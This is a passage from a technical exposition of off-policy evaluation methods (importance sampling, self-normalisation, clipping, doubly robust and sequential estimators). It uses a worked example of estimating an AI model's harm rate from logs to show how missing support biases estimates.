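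Log C takes this to an extreme. An execution there has a weight of 100,000, and a log of 10,000 records contains a harmful one about once in 500 logs. Such a log gives an estimate of roughly 10 harms per request, although a request can do at most one harm. The other 499 give about 0.004. The average is

0.004 + (1/500) × 10 = 0.024,

so IPS is exactly unbiased for Log C, as the theory promises. No individual log gives an estimate anywhere near 0.024. The standard error is 0.45, and matching a live test of 10,000 requests would take some 850 million records.

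If the evaluator codes safety instead of harm, the implied harm rate is near 0.104 in about 99% of the logs. Most of the remaining logs contain one harmless execution, which adds 10 to the estimated safety rate and lowers the implied harm rate to about −9.9.

### Logs designed for the purpose

Importance sampling has a much better reputation in simulation, where the analyst chooses the sampling distribution. Owen estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks, with random durations, takes more than 70 days. In ordinary simulation, this happened twice in 10,000 runs. His first attempt at importance sampling made every task four times as long on average, and a single run received 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path reduced the variance by a factor of about 1,200.

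The IPS estimate of the harm rate has the smallest variance when the logging policy takes each action in proportion to π(a)·√m(a). For the assistant, that policy would never refuse and would execute 53% of the time. With 10,000 records, it would give a standard error of 0.0008, about half that from running the target policy itself, but it would do harm in 11% of requests. A cautious operator's log is nearly the opposite, because a cautious policy avoids the actions whose records are most useful for estimating harm.

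*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) describes a milder design, which includes the target distribution in the sampling distribution. If the target policy makes a share α of the logged decisions, no weight can exceed 1/α. If the operator behind Log A had let the new policy handle one request in a hundred, chosen at random, executions would have had a probability of 0.001 and a weight of 100, and the log would have been almost the same as Log B.

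### Dividing by the weights

With a finished log, the evaluator can only change the calculation. One source of error is that the weights themselves fluctuate. With shared support they average 1 in expectation, but in logs like Log B their average typically misses by about 0.03. If every request did harm, IPS would give 0.97 for one log and 1.03 for another, though every record shows the same outcome. *Self-normalised* IPS, which statisticians call the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

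V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The result is a weighted average of the logged outcomes, so it can't leave their range. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the estimate, so it also doesn't matter whether the evaluator codes harm or safety. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, show that IPS, which lacks these properties, can badly mislead a search for the policy with the best estimate. In their example, the old policy chooses uniformly among k actions, and the loss is −2 for the right action and −1 for any other. If no context occurs twice in the log, a policy that repeats the logged actions has an estimated loss of −k or lower, because every record has a weight of k. With 100 actions, the estimate is −100 or lower, although no policy's true loss can be below −2. If 2 is added to every loss, the search instead favours policies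 that avoid the logged actions, because their estimated loss is zero.

Self-normalisation gives up exact unbiasedness in return. With shared support, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the variance is approximately

(1/n) · E₀[ w²(y − V(π))² ].

For Log B, the self-normalised estimator has a standard error of 0.0139 whether the evaluator codes harm or safety as 1. The standard error of IPS is 0.0142 with harm coded as 1 and 0.0298 with safety coded as 1, so the benefit of self-normalisation is negligible in the first case and large in the second. Swaminathan and Joachims cite Hesterberg's finding that self-normalisation tends to help when fluctuations in the weights matter more than fluctuations in the outcomes. With harm coded as 1, most of the uncertainty comes from how many executions happened to be harmful, and self-normalisation does little to reduce it.

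In Log C, self-normalisation prevents the estimate of 10 harms per request, and a log with one harmful execution gives about 0.92 instead. But 99% of logs now give 0.0044, and the average over all logs is about 0.006, a quarter of the true rate. The bias vanishes as the log grows, but here that takes many millions of records.

In Log A the bias never vanishes. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the expected average weight and the unsupported mass add up to 1, so the average weight in Log A tends to 0.9 and the estimate to 0.004/0.9 = 0.0044. This is the harm rate of the target policy restricted to refusing and answering. Both codings give this value, and their agreement could easily be mistaken for evidence that the estimate is sound. Using this estimate for the full target policy amounts to assuming that executions do as much harm, on average, as the policy's other decisions.

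The estimate approaches the average outcome over the target policy's supported decisions. When there are many contexts, this average gives more weight to those where the old policy could take most of the target policy's actions. It therefore generally differs from the value of a policy that drops the unsupported actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest within each context.

Dividing by the average weight can even make a correct estimate wrong. Owen notes that self-normalisation requires the logging policy to give some probability to every action the target policy might take, including those whose outcome is zero. The log of the assistant that never refuses, for example, lacks the refusals that make up half of the target policy's responses. Plain IPS still averages the correct 0.024 because refusals are harmless, but the weights average 0.5, so the self-normalised estimate tends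 to 0.024/0.5 = 0.048.

### Subtracting a baseline

Another way to stop the weights' fluctuations from entering the estimate is to subtract a constant β from every outcome before weighting and add it back afterwards:

V̂ = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − β).

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, explain that this leaves the estimate unbiased and can reduce its variance, which otherwise grows with the square of the quantity being estimated. IPS was therefore much noisier when the outcome was coded as safety, which averaged 0.976, than when it was coded as harm.

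Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that with enough data, the best baseline is at least as accurate as self-normalisation. The proof rests on the fact that for long logs, self-normalisation is nearly the same as setting β = V(π). The baseline with the smallest variance is

β* = Cov(w, wy)/Var(w),

which usually differs from V(π). In Log B, β* is 0.183, close to the harm rate of an execution, and the standard error falls to 0.0128. That is 14% less variance than with self-normalisation. Estimating β* from the same records introduces a small bias, again of order 1/n, which the evaluator can avoid by estimating it on a separate part of the log. Jeunen and Gupta still regard self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small logs.

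Their theorem assumes that the weights average 1. When support is missing, β stops being a harmless device for reducing variance. In Log A the estimate tends to

0.004 + 0.1β,

which is the formula for the worst-case interval with β in place of the unknown harm rate of executing, so choosing β amounts to guessing that rate. Applying the formula for β* to Log A gives about 0.012, roughly the harm rate of an answer in words, and an estimate of 0.0052.

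### Clipping and shrinking large weights

A more drastic method is to limit the weights. *Clipping* replaces each weight w with min(w, M) for some cap M. The estimate then counts an action with a larger weight less often than the target policy takes it, and the expected loss from this is the bias

−E₀[ max(w − M, 0) · y ].

The next table gives the effect in Log B. The root mean squared error combines bias and standard error.

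| Cap M | Average estimate | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no effect) | 0.024 | 0.0142 | 0.0142 |
| 67 | 0.017 | 0.0096 | 0.0116 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.0072 | 0.0123 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0019 | 0.0181 |

A cap near 67 is best, but finding it requires knowing the harm rates that the evaluator is trying to estimate. With a cap of 10, the estimates average a quarter of the true value, but the evaluator would see only that they agree closely with one another.

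Clipping also makes the estimate depend on how the outcome is coded, even when the log has full support. With a cap of 50, the average estimate of the harm rate is 0.014 if the evaluator codes harm and 0.064 if the evaluator codes safety. The true rate lies between the two. Swaminathan and Joachims note more generally that capping the weights makes IPS more sensitive to adding a constant to the outcomes. Clipping is cautious in a log of clicks, where it understates the benefit of a new policy, but in a log of harms it understates the danger. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate of harm should either code safety or add an allowance for the lost weight.

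*Shrinkage* reduces the weights smoothly instead of cutting them off. One version, which appears in *Estimators*, a page of documentation for the Open Bandit Pipeline software, replaces w with

λw/(w² + λ)

for some λ ≥ 0. The page gives it for a doubly robust estimator, but one can use the same weights in IPS. As λ grows, the formula approaches the original weight, and at λ = 0 every weight is zero. With λ = 10,000, an answer's weight in Log B barely changes and an execution's falls from 100 to 50.

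Once the original weight exceeds √λ, however, the new weight shrinks as the original grows. With the same λ, an execution in Log C has a weight of 0.1, less than that of a refusal. If we drew the one log in a hundred that contains an execution, the estimate would almost ignore it. This makes sense for minimising average error, since a single record is weak evidence about a tenth of the target policy's decisions, but it is a poor way to handle the only evidence about the most dangerous action.

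*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) combines "exponential smoothing" of the weights with pessimism, which means choosing policies by a bound that allows for an overly favourable estimate. The bound comes from a theory of sampling error, so it deals with the noise that large weights cause.

### The same log under every method

All these methods were designed for large or unstable weights, and Log A's weights are neither. The largest is 4, so a cap of 50 changes nothing. The standard error of IPS on Log A is only 0.0013, slightly smaller than a live test's. As Sachdeva and colleagues stress, the problem is bias, which clipping can't remove. The table shows the value each method converges to as Log A grows, and what the harm rate for executing would have to be for that value to be correct.

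| Method applied to Log A | Estimated harm rate | Implied harm rate of executing |
|---|---|---|
| IPS, harm coded as 1 | 0.004 | 0 |
| IPS, safety coded as 1 | 0.104 | 1 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| IPS with β* as baseline | 0.0052 | 0.012 |
| IPS clipped at 50, harm coded as 1 | 0.004 | 0 |
| True value | 0.024 | 0.20 |

Except in the bottom row, the numbers in the last column come from the arithmetic of each method and not from any observed execution.

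The error grows as the target policy moves further from the logging policy. Consider a policy that executes 99% of the time and refuses otherwise, with a true harm rate of 0.198. Log A contains about 9,000 refusals, all harmless, and nothing else this policy would do. Every method in the table estimates its harm rate as zero, except IPS with safety coded as 1, which gives 0.99. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how training with self-normalised estimates can raise a policy's estimated reward by moving probability to where the log has no data. Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated harm rate on Log A could therefore select one that executes almost every time.

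## Outcome models and doubly robust estimators

With importance weighting, an evaluator learns about each action only from that action's own records. An *outcome model* looks for patterns across records instead. The evaluator fits a function m̂(x, a) to the log, by regression or another learning method, and uses it to predict the outcome of any action in any context. The *direct method* averages these predictions over what the target policy would do:

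V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · m̂(xᵢ, a).

The formula has no weights, so a few heavily weighted records can't dominate the estimate, and the evaluator doesn't need the propensities. It also gives an estimate for every target policy, even one whose actions never appear in the log. Wang says that the usual ways of ranking products and ads by predicted response are direct methods, and that in practice the outcome models are never exactly right.

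If Δ(x, a) = m̂(x, a) − m(x, a) is the model's error, the bias of the direct method is

Eₓ[ Σₐ π(a|x) · Δ(x, a) ].

The model therefore has to be accurate for the *target* policy's actions, but the fitting procedure minimises errors on the logging policy's actions. Dudík, Langford and Li warn in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) that such a model may be accurate mainly in areas that don't matter. Suppose an evaluator fits a crude model to Log B, with a single harm rate for everything except refusals. The log should contain 12 harmful outcomes among 1,010 answers and executions, so the model predicts about 0.012 for both. Its average squared prediction error on the log is only 3% higher than if it used the true harm rates, but the direct method gives 0.006, a quarter of the true value (0.024).

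### Extrapolation beyond the log

In Log A, the prediction for executions is pure extrapolation. Suppose the model scores each action by how much the assistant does, with 0 for refusing, 1 for answering and 2 for executing. The logged harm rates are 0 for refusing and 0.01 for answering. A straight line through these points predicts 0.02 for executing, and a curve that rises with the square of the score predicts 0.04. A model that treats every action except refusing as equally risky predicts 0.01.

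All three models fit Log A equally well, and the direct method gives 0.006, 0.008 and 0.005 respectively. Testing on held-out records wouldn't help to choose among them, because those records contain no executions either. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) lists this as a general weakness of the direct method: its bias depends on how well the chosen family of models can represent the truth, which is difficult to quantify.

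### Adding a weighted correction

Where the log does contain the target policy's actions, the evaluator can check the model against their outcomes. The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and adds the model's errors on the logged records, weighted as in IPS:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · m̂(xᵢ, a) + ŵᵢ · (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ], where ŵᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π̂0(aᵢ|xᵢ).

Here π̂0 is the evaluator's estimate of the propensity, which may be wrong. Setting m̂ to zero everywhere gives IPS. Statisticians used estimators of this form for survey and regression problems from the 1970s, and James Robins and his co-authors developed them for incomplete data in the 1990s. Dudík, Langford and Li applied them to contextual bandits, and *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended them to sequences of decisions.

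The name comes from the estimator's bias. Take one context x, and assume that the evaluator fitted m̂ and π̂0 on separate data. The logging policy draws action a with probability π0(a|x), so the expected correction is

Σ π0(a|x) · [π(a|x)/π̂0(a|x)] · (m(x, a) − m̂(x, a)) = −Σ π(a|x) · [π0(a|x)/π̂0(a|x)] · Δ(x, a).

The direct method's bias in this context is Σ π(a|x) · Δ(x, a). Adding the two and averaging over contexts gives

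bias = Eₓ[ Σₐ π(a|x) · δ(x, a) · Δ(x, a) ], where δ(x, a) = 1 − π0(a|x)/π̂0(a|x).

The doubly robust estimator's bias is an average of products of the propensity error δ and the model error Δ. It is zero if either the propensities or the model is right, however wrong the other is. If both are slightly wrong, the product is smaller than either error. Suppose the evaluator of Log B believes that the old policy executed with probability 0.002 when the true probability was 0.001, so that δ = 0.5, and uses a model that predicts 0.15 for executions when the correct value is 0.20. On average, the direct method is then too low by 0.005, IPS by 0.01, and the doubly robust estimator by 0.0025.

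The separate data matter because if the evaluator fitted the model by taking each action's average outcome in the same log, the errors for each action would sum to zero. The correction would then be zero, leaving only the direct method's estimate. A common remedy is to split the log in two, fit the model on each half, correct it on the other, and average the two results. In Log B, each half would have about five executions.

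### Unsupported actions have no correction

The derivation includes every action the target policy might take, but an action with π0(a|x) = 0 contributes nothing to the correction. No record of it exists, so the evaluator never sees how far its outcome is from the prediction. In the formula for the bias, π0(a|x) = 0 makes δ equal to 1, whatever positive value the evaluator assigns to π̂0. The product is then the model error alone. Knowing the propensities exactly removes the bias for supported actions and leaves

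Eₓ[ Σ π(a|x) · Δ(x, a) ], where the sum is over the actions with π0(a|x) = 0.

For Log A, a model that predicts 0.01 for executions is wrong by −0.19 on a tenth of the target policy's decisions. The bias is −0.019, and the doubly robust estimate tends to 0.005 when the true harm rate is 0.024. More generally, it tends to

0.004 + 0.1 · m̂(execute),

whatever the model predicts for refusals and answers. The worst-case interval of 0.004 to 0.104 thus reappears, with the model's prediction picking one point in it. The standard error is about 0.0013, the same as for IPS, so nothing in the calculation would alert the evaluator to an error fifteen times as large.

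Correcting the model's predictions only for supported actions can move the estimate further from the truth. A model that predicted 0.05 for answers and 0.01 for executions would give a direct-method estimate of 0.021, which is close to the truth because the two errors nearly cancel. The doubly robust estimator removes only the error for answers, so the estimate falls to 0.005.

### Noise that a perfect model cannot remove

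In Log B every action has support and the propensities are exact, so the doubly robust estimator is unbiased with any model. Its remaining error is variance. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give a formula for it that separates the part a better model can reduce:

n · Var(V̂) = E₀[w²σ²] + Varₓ(Σₐ π(a|x) · m(x, a)) + Eₓ[Var₀(wΔ | x)].

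Here σ² is the variance of the outcome for a given context and action. The middle term is the variation between contexts, which is zero for the assistant. Only the last term, the weighted model error, depends on the model.

A yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.20 has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and in Log B the weights multiply it a great deal. Answers and executions together give

E₀[w²σ²] = 0.1 × 4² × 0.0099 + 0.001 × 100² × 0.16 = 1.616.

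If the model predicts 0.01 for executions, its error adds 0.361 to the per-sample variance, and the standard error is 0.0141, barely below the 0.0142 of IPS. A perfect model removes that term and lowers the standard error to 0.0127. IPS with a single well-chosen baseline already achieves 0.0128, so here even a perfect model gains almost nothing over a constant.

It is easy to see why by collecting everything in the estimate that involves the prediction for executions. If the log contains N executions, these terms add up to

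(0.1 − 0.01N) · m̂(execute).

When the log contains the expected ten executions, the model's prediction cancels out of the doubly robust estimate. The model can compensate for too many or too few executions in the log, but not for an unrepresentative number of harmful ones among them. If all ten were harmless and the model correctly predicted 0.20, the correction would lower an accurate estimate of 0.024 to about 0.004.

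Log C combines this problem with the one in Log A. In the 99% of logs without an execution, the estimate is about 0.004 + 0.1 · m̂(execute), exactly as it is without support. In the other 1%, the execution's weight is so large that the overall standard error is 0.40 even with a perfect model.

An outcome model helps most when the context and action almost determine the outcome. If the log recorded each command, and a few recognisable commands caused all the harm, σ² would be near zero and a good model could remove most of the variance within each context. The evaluator would still need enough executions to learn which commands were harmful.

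### What the variants do with large weights

If noise multiplied by large weights is the problem, one response is to stop using those weights. The *SWITCH* estimator of Wang and colleagues uses IPS or the doubly robust estimator for actions with a weight of at most τ, and the outcome model alone for the rest. With IPS for the small weights, it is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ wᵢyᵢ · 1{wᵢ ≤ τ} + Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · m̂(xᵢ, a) · 1{w(xᵢ, a) > τ} ].

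A threshold of zero gives the direct method, and a very large one gives ordinary weighting. With any threshold of at least 4 but below 100, SWITCH treats Log B as if it were Log A and gives 0.004 + 0.1 · m̂(execute) on average.

Wang and colleagues choose the τ that minimises the estimated variance plus the square of the largest possible bias. In Log B, switching could cause a bias of up to 0.1, which adds 0.01 when squared, while the variance of weighting is only 0.0002. The rule would typically keep the weights unless the log had fewer than about 200 records. In Log C, the true variance is large enough to justify switching, but almost every such log lacks an execution, so the *estimated* variance is tiny and the rule still keeps the weights.

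*Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues, 2019) reduces the weights in the correction instead of dropping them. It chooses the weights that minimise an upper bound on the mean squared error. Minimising a bound that makes no assumption about the model's quality leads to clipping. Minimising one that becomes tighter as the model improves leads to smooth shrinkage, which replaces each weight w with λw/(w² + λ). The model's prediction fills in for the part of the outcome removed by reducing the weights, where IPS would use zero, so the reduction causes bias only to the extent that the prediction is wrong.

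The table compares these methods on Log B, using models fixed in advance that are correct for refusals and answers.

| Method applied to Log B | Average estimate if the model predicts 0.01 for executions | Root mean squared error with that model | Root mean squared error with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 0.024 | 0.0141 | 0.0127 |
| Doubly robust, shrunk weights, λ = 10,000 | 0.0145 | 0.0119 | 0.0064 |
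| SWITCH, τ = 50 | 0.005 | 0.0190 | 0.0013 |
| Direct method | 0.005 | 0.0190 | 0 |

A method's accuracy depends more on the model when the method relies less on the executions in the log. Shrinking the weights gives the smallest error with the bad model and halves the error with the perfect one. But the value of λ that works well here depends on harm rates the evaluator doesn't know, and with the bad model the average estimate is still 40% too low.

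The compromises did well in tests. Wang and colleagues turned ten classification datasets into bandit problems by revealing only whether the logged label was correct. SWITCH combined with the doubly robust estimator beat the standard methods across the datasets, and by a wider margin when the researchers replaced half of the outcomes with coin tosses. Su and colleagues report that their estimators typically did better than earlier ones across 108 conditions from nine datasets. Such tests measure errors on classification labels, which the logging policies revealed for all classes.

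The *more robust doubly robust* estimator of Farajtabar and colleagues keeps the same weights but fits the outcome model to minimise the variance of the final estimate instead of the prediction error on the log. For the earlier crude model, with one harm rate for both answers and executions, an ordinary fit to Log B gives a rate of 0.012, but the rate that minimises the variance is 0.177, because errors on executions carry the largest weights. Using that rate lowers the standard error from 0.0140 to 0.0129.

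A rate of 0.177 for answers is implausible, and the direct method would give 0.088 with this model. The estimator works only because the full weights remove the model's error. This helps explain why Su and colleagues found that such models perform poorly with shrunk weights. In Log A, which has no executions, the variance-minimising fit is about 0.01, and the estimate is again 0.005.

### When the efficiency bound is infinite

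The variance that remains with a perfect model has a wider significance. Among estimators whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the *efficiency bound* is the smallest variance, multiplied by n, that is achievable in large samples. The economist Jinyong Hahn derived it for treatment effects in 1998. For a policy value it is

Varₓ(Σₐ π(a|x) · m(x, a)) + E₀[w²σ²].

A doubly robust estimator reaches Hahn's bound if its model approaches the true outcome function fast enough as the log grows, whereas IPS with known propensities generally does not. However, Wang and colleagues prove that when contexts rarely recur, no estimator can improve on IPS by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Hahn's bound assumes that the evaluator can eventually learn the outcome function, for instance because it is smooth. Wang and colleagues assume only that expected outcomes lie within known limits,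 so records from one context may be uninformative about another. This difficulty disappears when there is only one context. For that case, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that a version of SWITCH is optimal up to a constant factor and reduces to IPS for long logs.

Both bounds contain squared weights, and both can become infinite without any action being strictly unsupported. Mou, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel-based off-policy estimation without overlap*, give an example in which x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the old policy takes the action of interest with probability (1 − x)^α. The target policy always takes it. If the outcome's variance is 1, the weighted part of the bound is

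∫₀¹ (1 − x)^(−α) dx,

which equals 1/(1 − α) for α below 1 and is infinite otherwise. The action lacks support only at the single point x = 1, but records become too rare near it.

As in the example of the queue, estimation remains possible, but the error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, at a speed that depends on what one assumes about the outcome function. Mou and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known family F, and replace E₀[w²σ²] with Vₙ², where

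Vₙ = √n · sup { Eₓ[Σₐ π(a|x) · f(x, a)] : f in F, E₀[f²/σ²] ≤ 1/(4n) }.

Here f is a change to the outcome function. The constraint keeps f so small on the logged actions that it can't be reliably detected from n records. The supremum is the most such a change could alter the policy value. This quantifies the argument about two worlds with the same log. When two worlds can't be distinguished from the log, the error can't be much smaller than the difference between their policy values.

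In their example, the family contains functions whose squared slope has a bounded average, and a short calculation gives the speed. A change confined to the last stretch of width h before x = 1 can reach a height of about √h. The logging policy takes the action there with probability of about h^α, so the change contributes roughly h · h^α · h = h^(α+2) to E₀[f²]. It stays hidden if this is below about 1/n, which allows a width of h = n^(−1/(α+2)). The change alters the policy value by about h · √h, and squaring that gives a mean squared error of

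n^(−3/(α+2)) for α > 1.

When α = 4, the squared error shrinks like 1/√n, and halving the typical error takes sixteen times as many records instead of four.

A direct method achieves these rates. Mou and colleagues fit a smooth curve to half of the log by kernel ridge regression, which penalises rough functions, and average its predictions over the contexts in the other half. The method doesn't use the propensities, and knowing them would not improve the rate for these families. The penalty must be weaker than the one that predicts outcomes best. In their simulations, choosing it by cross-validation, which aims for the best predictions, gave significantly worse estimates of the policy value. With α = 2, the squared error of their estimator fell as n^(−0.76), close to the theoretical n^(−0.75), while IPS behaved erratically.

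This accuracy comes from assuming smoothness, which lets records further from x = 1 inform estimates near it. Khan and colleagues object that the method effectively assumes a well-specified outcome model, one whose family contains the truth. In the assistant example, suppose the family F allows any harm rate for executions. Changing only that rate has no effect on the logged actions in Log A, so Vₙ grows like √n and the error never shrinks. The error could shrink only if F linked the harm rate of executing to that of answering, and nothing in the log supports such a link.

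### Is double robustness safe by default?

Dudík, Langford and Li concluded in 2011 that the doubly robust technique "virtually always improves" on IPS, and their experiments support this for the logs they used. On nine classification datasets, the direct method was off by 0.06 to 0.28. The doubly robust estimator reduced the typical error of IPS from 0.049 to 0.030 on the dataset with the most classes, and by about a quarter on three of the smallest datasets. On several larger datasets, the two estimators had practically equal errors. In another test, which estimated average visits to a web portal from an uneven sample of users, the doubly robust estimator reduced the error of IPS by an average of 13.6%.

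The classification logs, however, came from policies that chose every label with equal probability, so each log had full support and the largest weight was 26. With a larger weight and a noisier outcome, a bad model can make the doubly robust estimator noisier than IPS. In Log B, this happens if the model predicts more than about 0.40 for executions, because its error is then larger than the 0.20 that IPS in effect makes by predicting zero. A prediction of 0.90 raises the standard error to 0.0255. The documentation page *Estimators* likewise warns that with a wrong model the doubly robust estimator can have a larger error than IPS and perform poorly in practice.

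If the operator logged the propensities and every action has support, IPS is unbiased, so the second protection has no bias to remove. It can reduce bias when the evaluator must estimate the propensities, but then both models are likely to be somewhat wrong. Dudík and colleagues say that an accurate estimate of either is rare in practice. The product of the two errors is reassuring only if both are small, and for rare actions δ can be very large. Suppose the evaluator estimates the execution probability in Log B as 0.00025, a quarter of its true value, and the model predicts 0.01. Then δ is −3, and the doubly robust estimate averages 0.081. The direct method with the same model gives 0.005, an error a third as large. When a propensity is underestimated by more than a factor of two, the correction increases the bias for that action.

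Statisticians were arguing about the value of double robustness well before it was applied to bandit problems. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, a response to Kang and Schafer, described it as a topic that "still engenders some confusion and disagreement". Much of its appeal is that the estimator needs only the outcome model or the old policy's action probabilities to be correct, not both. For an action the old policy could not have taken, the estimate depends on the outcome model alone, and the log has no data to test it.

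The risk is greatest when an operator uses the estimates to choose a policy. With the model that predicts 0.01 for executions, the doubly robust estimates on Log A are 0.0100 for a policy that always answers in words and 0.0099 for the policy that executes 99% of the time. The second policy looks slightly safer, although it is far more dangerous, with a true harm rate of 0.198.

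## Sequences of decisions

So far, the assistant has handled each request separately. A hospital stay or a long computer task involves many decisions, and the evaluator has to compare whole *trajectories*, meaning the states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The two policies differ only in how they choose actions, so the probabilities of the states cancel out of the ratio. A trajectory's weight up to step t is the product of its single-step weights:

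Wₜ = w₁ · w₂ · … · wₜ, where wₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ)/π0(aₜ|sₜ).

If the steps are independent, the mean squared weights multiply as well. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the target policy picks the first with probability 0.72. The mean squared weight of one decision is then about 1.2, so the effective sample size of a log of single decisions is about five sixths of the number of decisions. The mean squared weight grows to 1.2²⁰, or about 38, after 20 steps, which gives 10,000 logged trajectories an effective sample size of about 260, and it reaches about 83 million after 100 steps.

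The average weight is still 1, but almost no logged trajectory has a weight near 1. A typical 100-step trajectory in the log contains each action about 50 times and has a weight of about 0.00002. The target policy would typically take the first action 72 times, and only about one logged trajectory in 160,000 contains it that often. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this exponential growth of the variance with trajectory length the "curse of horizon".

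Missing support also gets worse as sequences get longer. Suppose the assistant handles tasks of 20 requests, with the same probabilities and harm rates at every request. The target policy then does 20 × 0.024 = 0.48 harms per task on average. It executes a command in 10% of its decisions, but in 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of its tasks. The policy behind Log A can't produce any of those trajectories, because a single unsupported decision rules out the whole trajectory, even if the old policy might well have made the other 19.

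### Weighting each reward by its past

Some of this loss is avoidable. An action can't affect a reward that came before it, so the reward at step t needs only the weights up to step t. Precup, Sutton and Singh proposed this in 2000 as *per-decision* importance sampling:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t−1) · Wₜ · rₜ,

where the outer sum is over trajectories and γ is the discount factor, or 1 if later rewards count in full. With shared support, the later weights average 1 whatever has happened before, so leaving them out removes noise without adding bias. In the coin-toss example with 20 steps, the mean squared weight, averaged over the rewards, falls from 38 to 11.

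The growth is still exponential, and per-decision weighting doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end. For example, a patient's survival depends on every earlier treatment, so its weight is still the full product. Per-decision weighting also requires the same overlap as trajectory weighting up to the time of each reward. In Log A, it can use the harms that occur before a task's first execution, but nothing after that execution.

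### Predicting the rest of the trajectory

An outcome model for a sequence has to predict later rewards as well as the next one. Its target is the *Q-function*, Q(s, a), the expected sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on. *Fitted Q-evaluation* learns this function by working backwards. At the last step, the evaluator fits an ordinary regression of the reward on the state and action. At the step before, the quantity to predict is

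r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) · q̂(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state in the log, the sum is over the actions available there, and q̂ is the function fitted for the following step. The evaluator repeats this until the first step. When there is no fixed last step, the same regression is run over and over until q̂ stops changing.

The method does not multiply weights. The log must contain the states and actions that the target policy would visit, but they can be spread across different trajectories, none of which has to resemble the target policy's. This relies on a *Markov assumption*, that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Under this assumption, an evaluator can join the beginning of one trajectory to the end of another.

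Where the log lacks an action, q̂ extrapolates, and in a sequence this also affects the estimates for actions the log contains. The value fitted for a logged refusal includes the predicted outcome of the target policy's next decision, which may be an execution. In Log A, a guess about executions therefore enters the fitted values of refusals and answers at every step except the last. The regressions can all fit well even if that guess is wrong, because the values they are fitted to include it.

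Jiang and Li's *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* combines the Q-function with weights. It applies the single-step correction to every transition:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ v̂(s₁) + Σₜ γ^(t−1) · Wₜ · (rₜ + γ v̂(sₜ₊₁) − q̂(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where v̂(s) is the average of q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions. The last bracket is the difference between what q̂ predicted before the transition and what it predicts afterwards, with the actual reward included. As in the single-step case, either a correct q̂ or correct propensities remove the bias, but the propensities now do so only if every trajectory has support.

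Even with a correct q̂, the randomness of rewards and transitions again remains, and Wₜ now multiplies it. If the mean squared weight is 1.2 per step, the variance from the twentieth transition is multiplied by about 38. The estimator therefore still depends on whole-trajectory overlap, unless the environment is nearly deterministic and the model nearly perfect. In 2016, Thomas and Brunskill proposed self-normalising the weights, and also proposed a second method, MAGIC. MAGIC uses weights for the early part of a trajectory and the model for the rest, and combines the estimates from several switching points. This reduces the number of weights multiplied together but gives less protection against a wrong model.

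### Weighting states instead of histories

Liu and colleagues avoid the product by changing what they weight. They ask how often each policy visits a state, in the long run or with later visits discounted. If d(s) is this frequency under the target policy and d0(s) under the logging policy, the target policy's average reward per step is

E₀[ ω(s) · π(a|s)/π0(a|s) · r ], where ω(s) = d(s)/d0(s).

Each record's weight has only two factors, however long the trajectory. In one example, the states form a ring. The old policy moves clockwise with probability ρ and otherwise counterclockwise, and the target policy swaps these probabilities. If ρ is about 0.61, the mean squared weight per step is again 1.2, and trajectory weights are too variable to be useful over 100 steps. But both policies visit all the states equally often, so ω(s) = 1 everywhere and each record's mean squared weight stays at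 1.2.

Usually ω is unknown, because it depends on how the environment moves between states. Liu and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition. In the long-run case, for every state s′,

ω(s′) = E₀[ ω(s) · π(a|s)/π0(a|s) | the next state is s′ ].

A state matters more under the target policy if the transitions leading to it matter more. A log rarely contains many arrivals at exactly the same state, so the evaluator can't check this condition state by state. Instead, the method measures violations by multiplying the difference between the condition's two sides by a test function of s′ and averaging over the whole log. It then looks for the ω that minimizes the largest violation over a rich family of test functions. If the family includes the target policy's true value function, a small violation guarantees a small error in the estimated reward.

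This replaces whole-trajectory overlap with overlap in states and actions. Liu and colleagues assume that the logging policy visits every state with positive probability, and the action ratios still require shared support within each state. If requests in the assistant's tasks don't affect one another, there is only one state. In Log B, the mean squared weight is about 3 × 10²¹ for trajectories but still 11.9 for individual records.

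The next table gives the values the methods converge to on Log A. The model in the fourth row is correct for refusals and answers but predicts a harm rate of 0.01 for executions.

| Method applied to Log A | Estimated harms per 20-request task |
|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory weights | 0.011 |
| Per-decision weights | 0.035 |
| State and action weights | 0.080 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation or sequential doubly robust | 0.100 |
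| True value | 0.480 |

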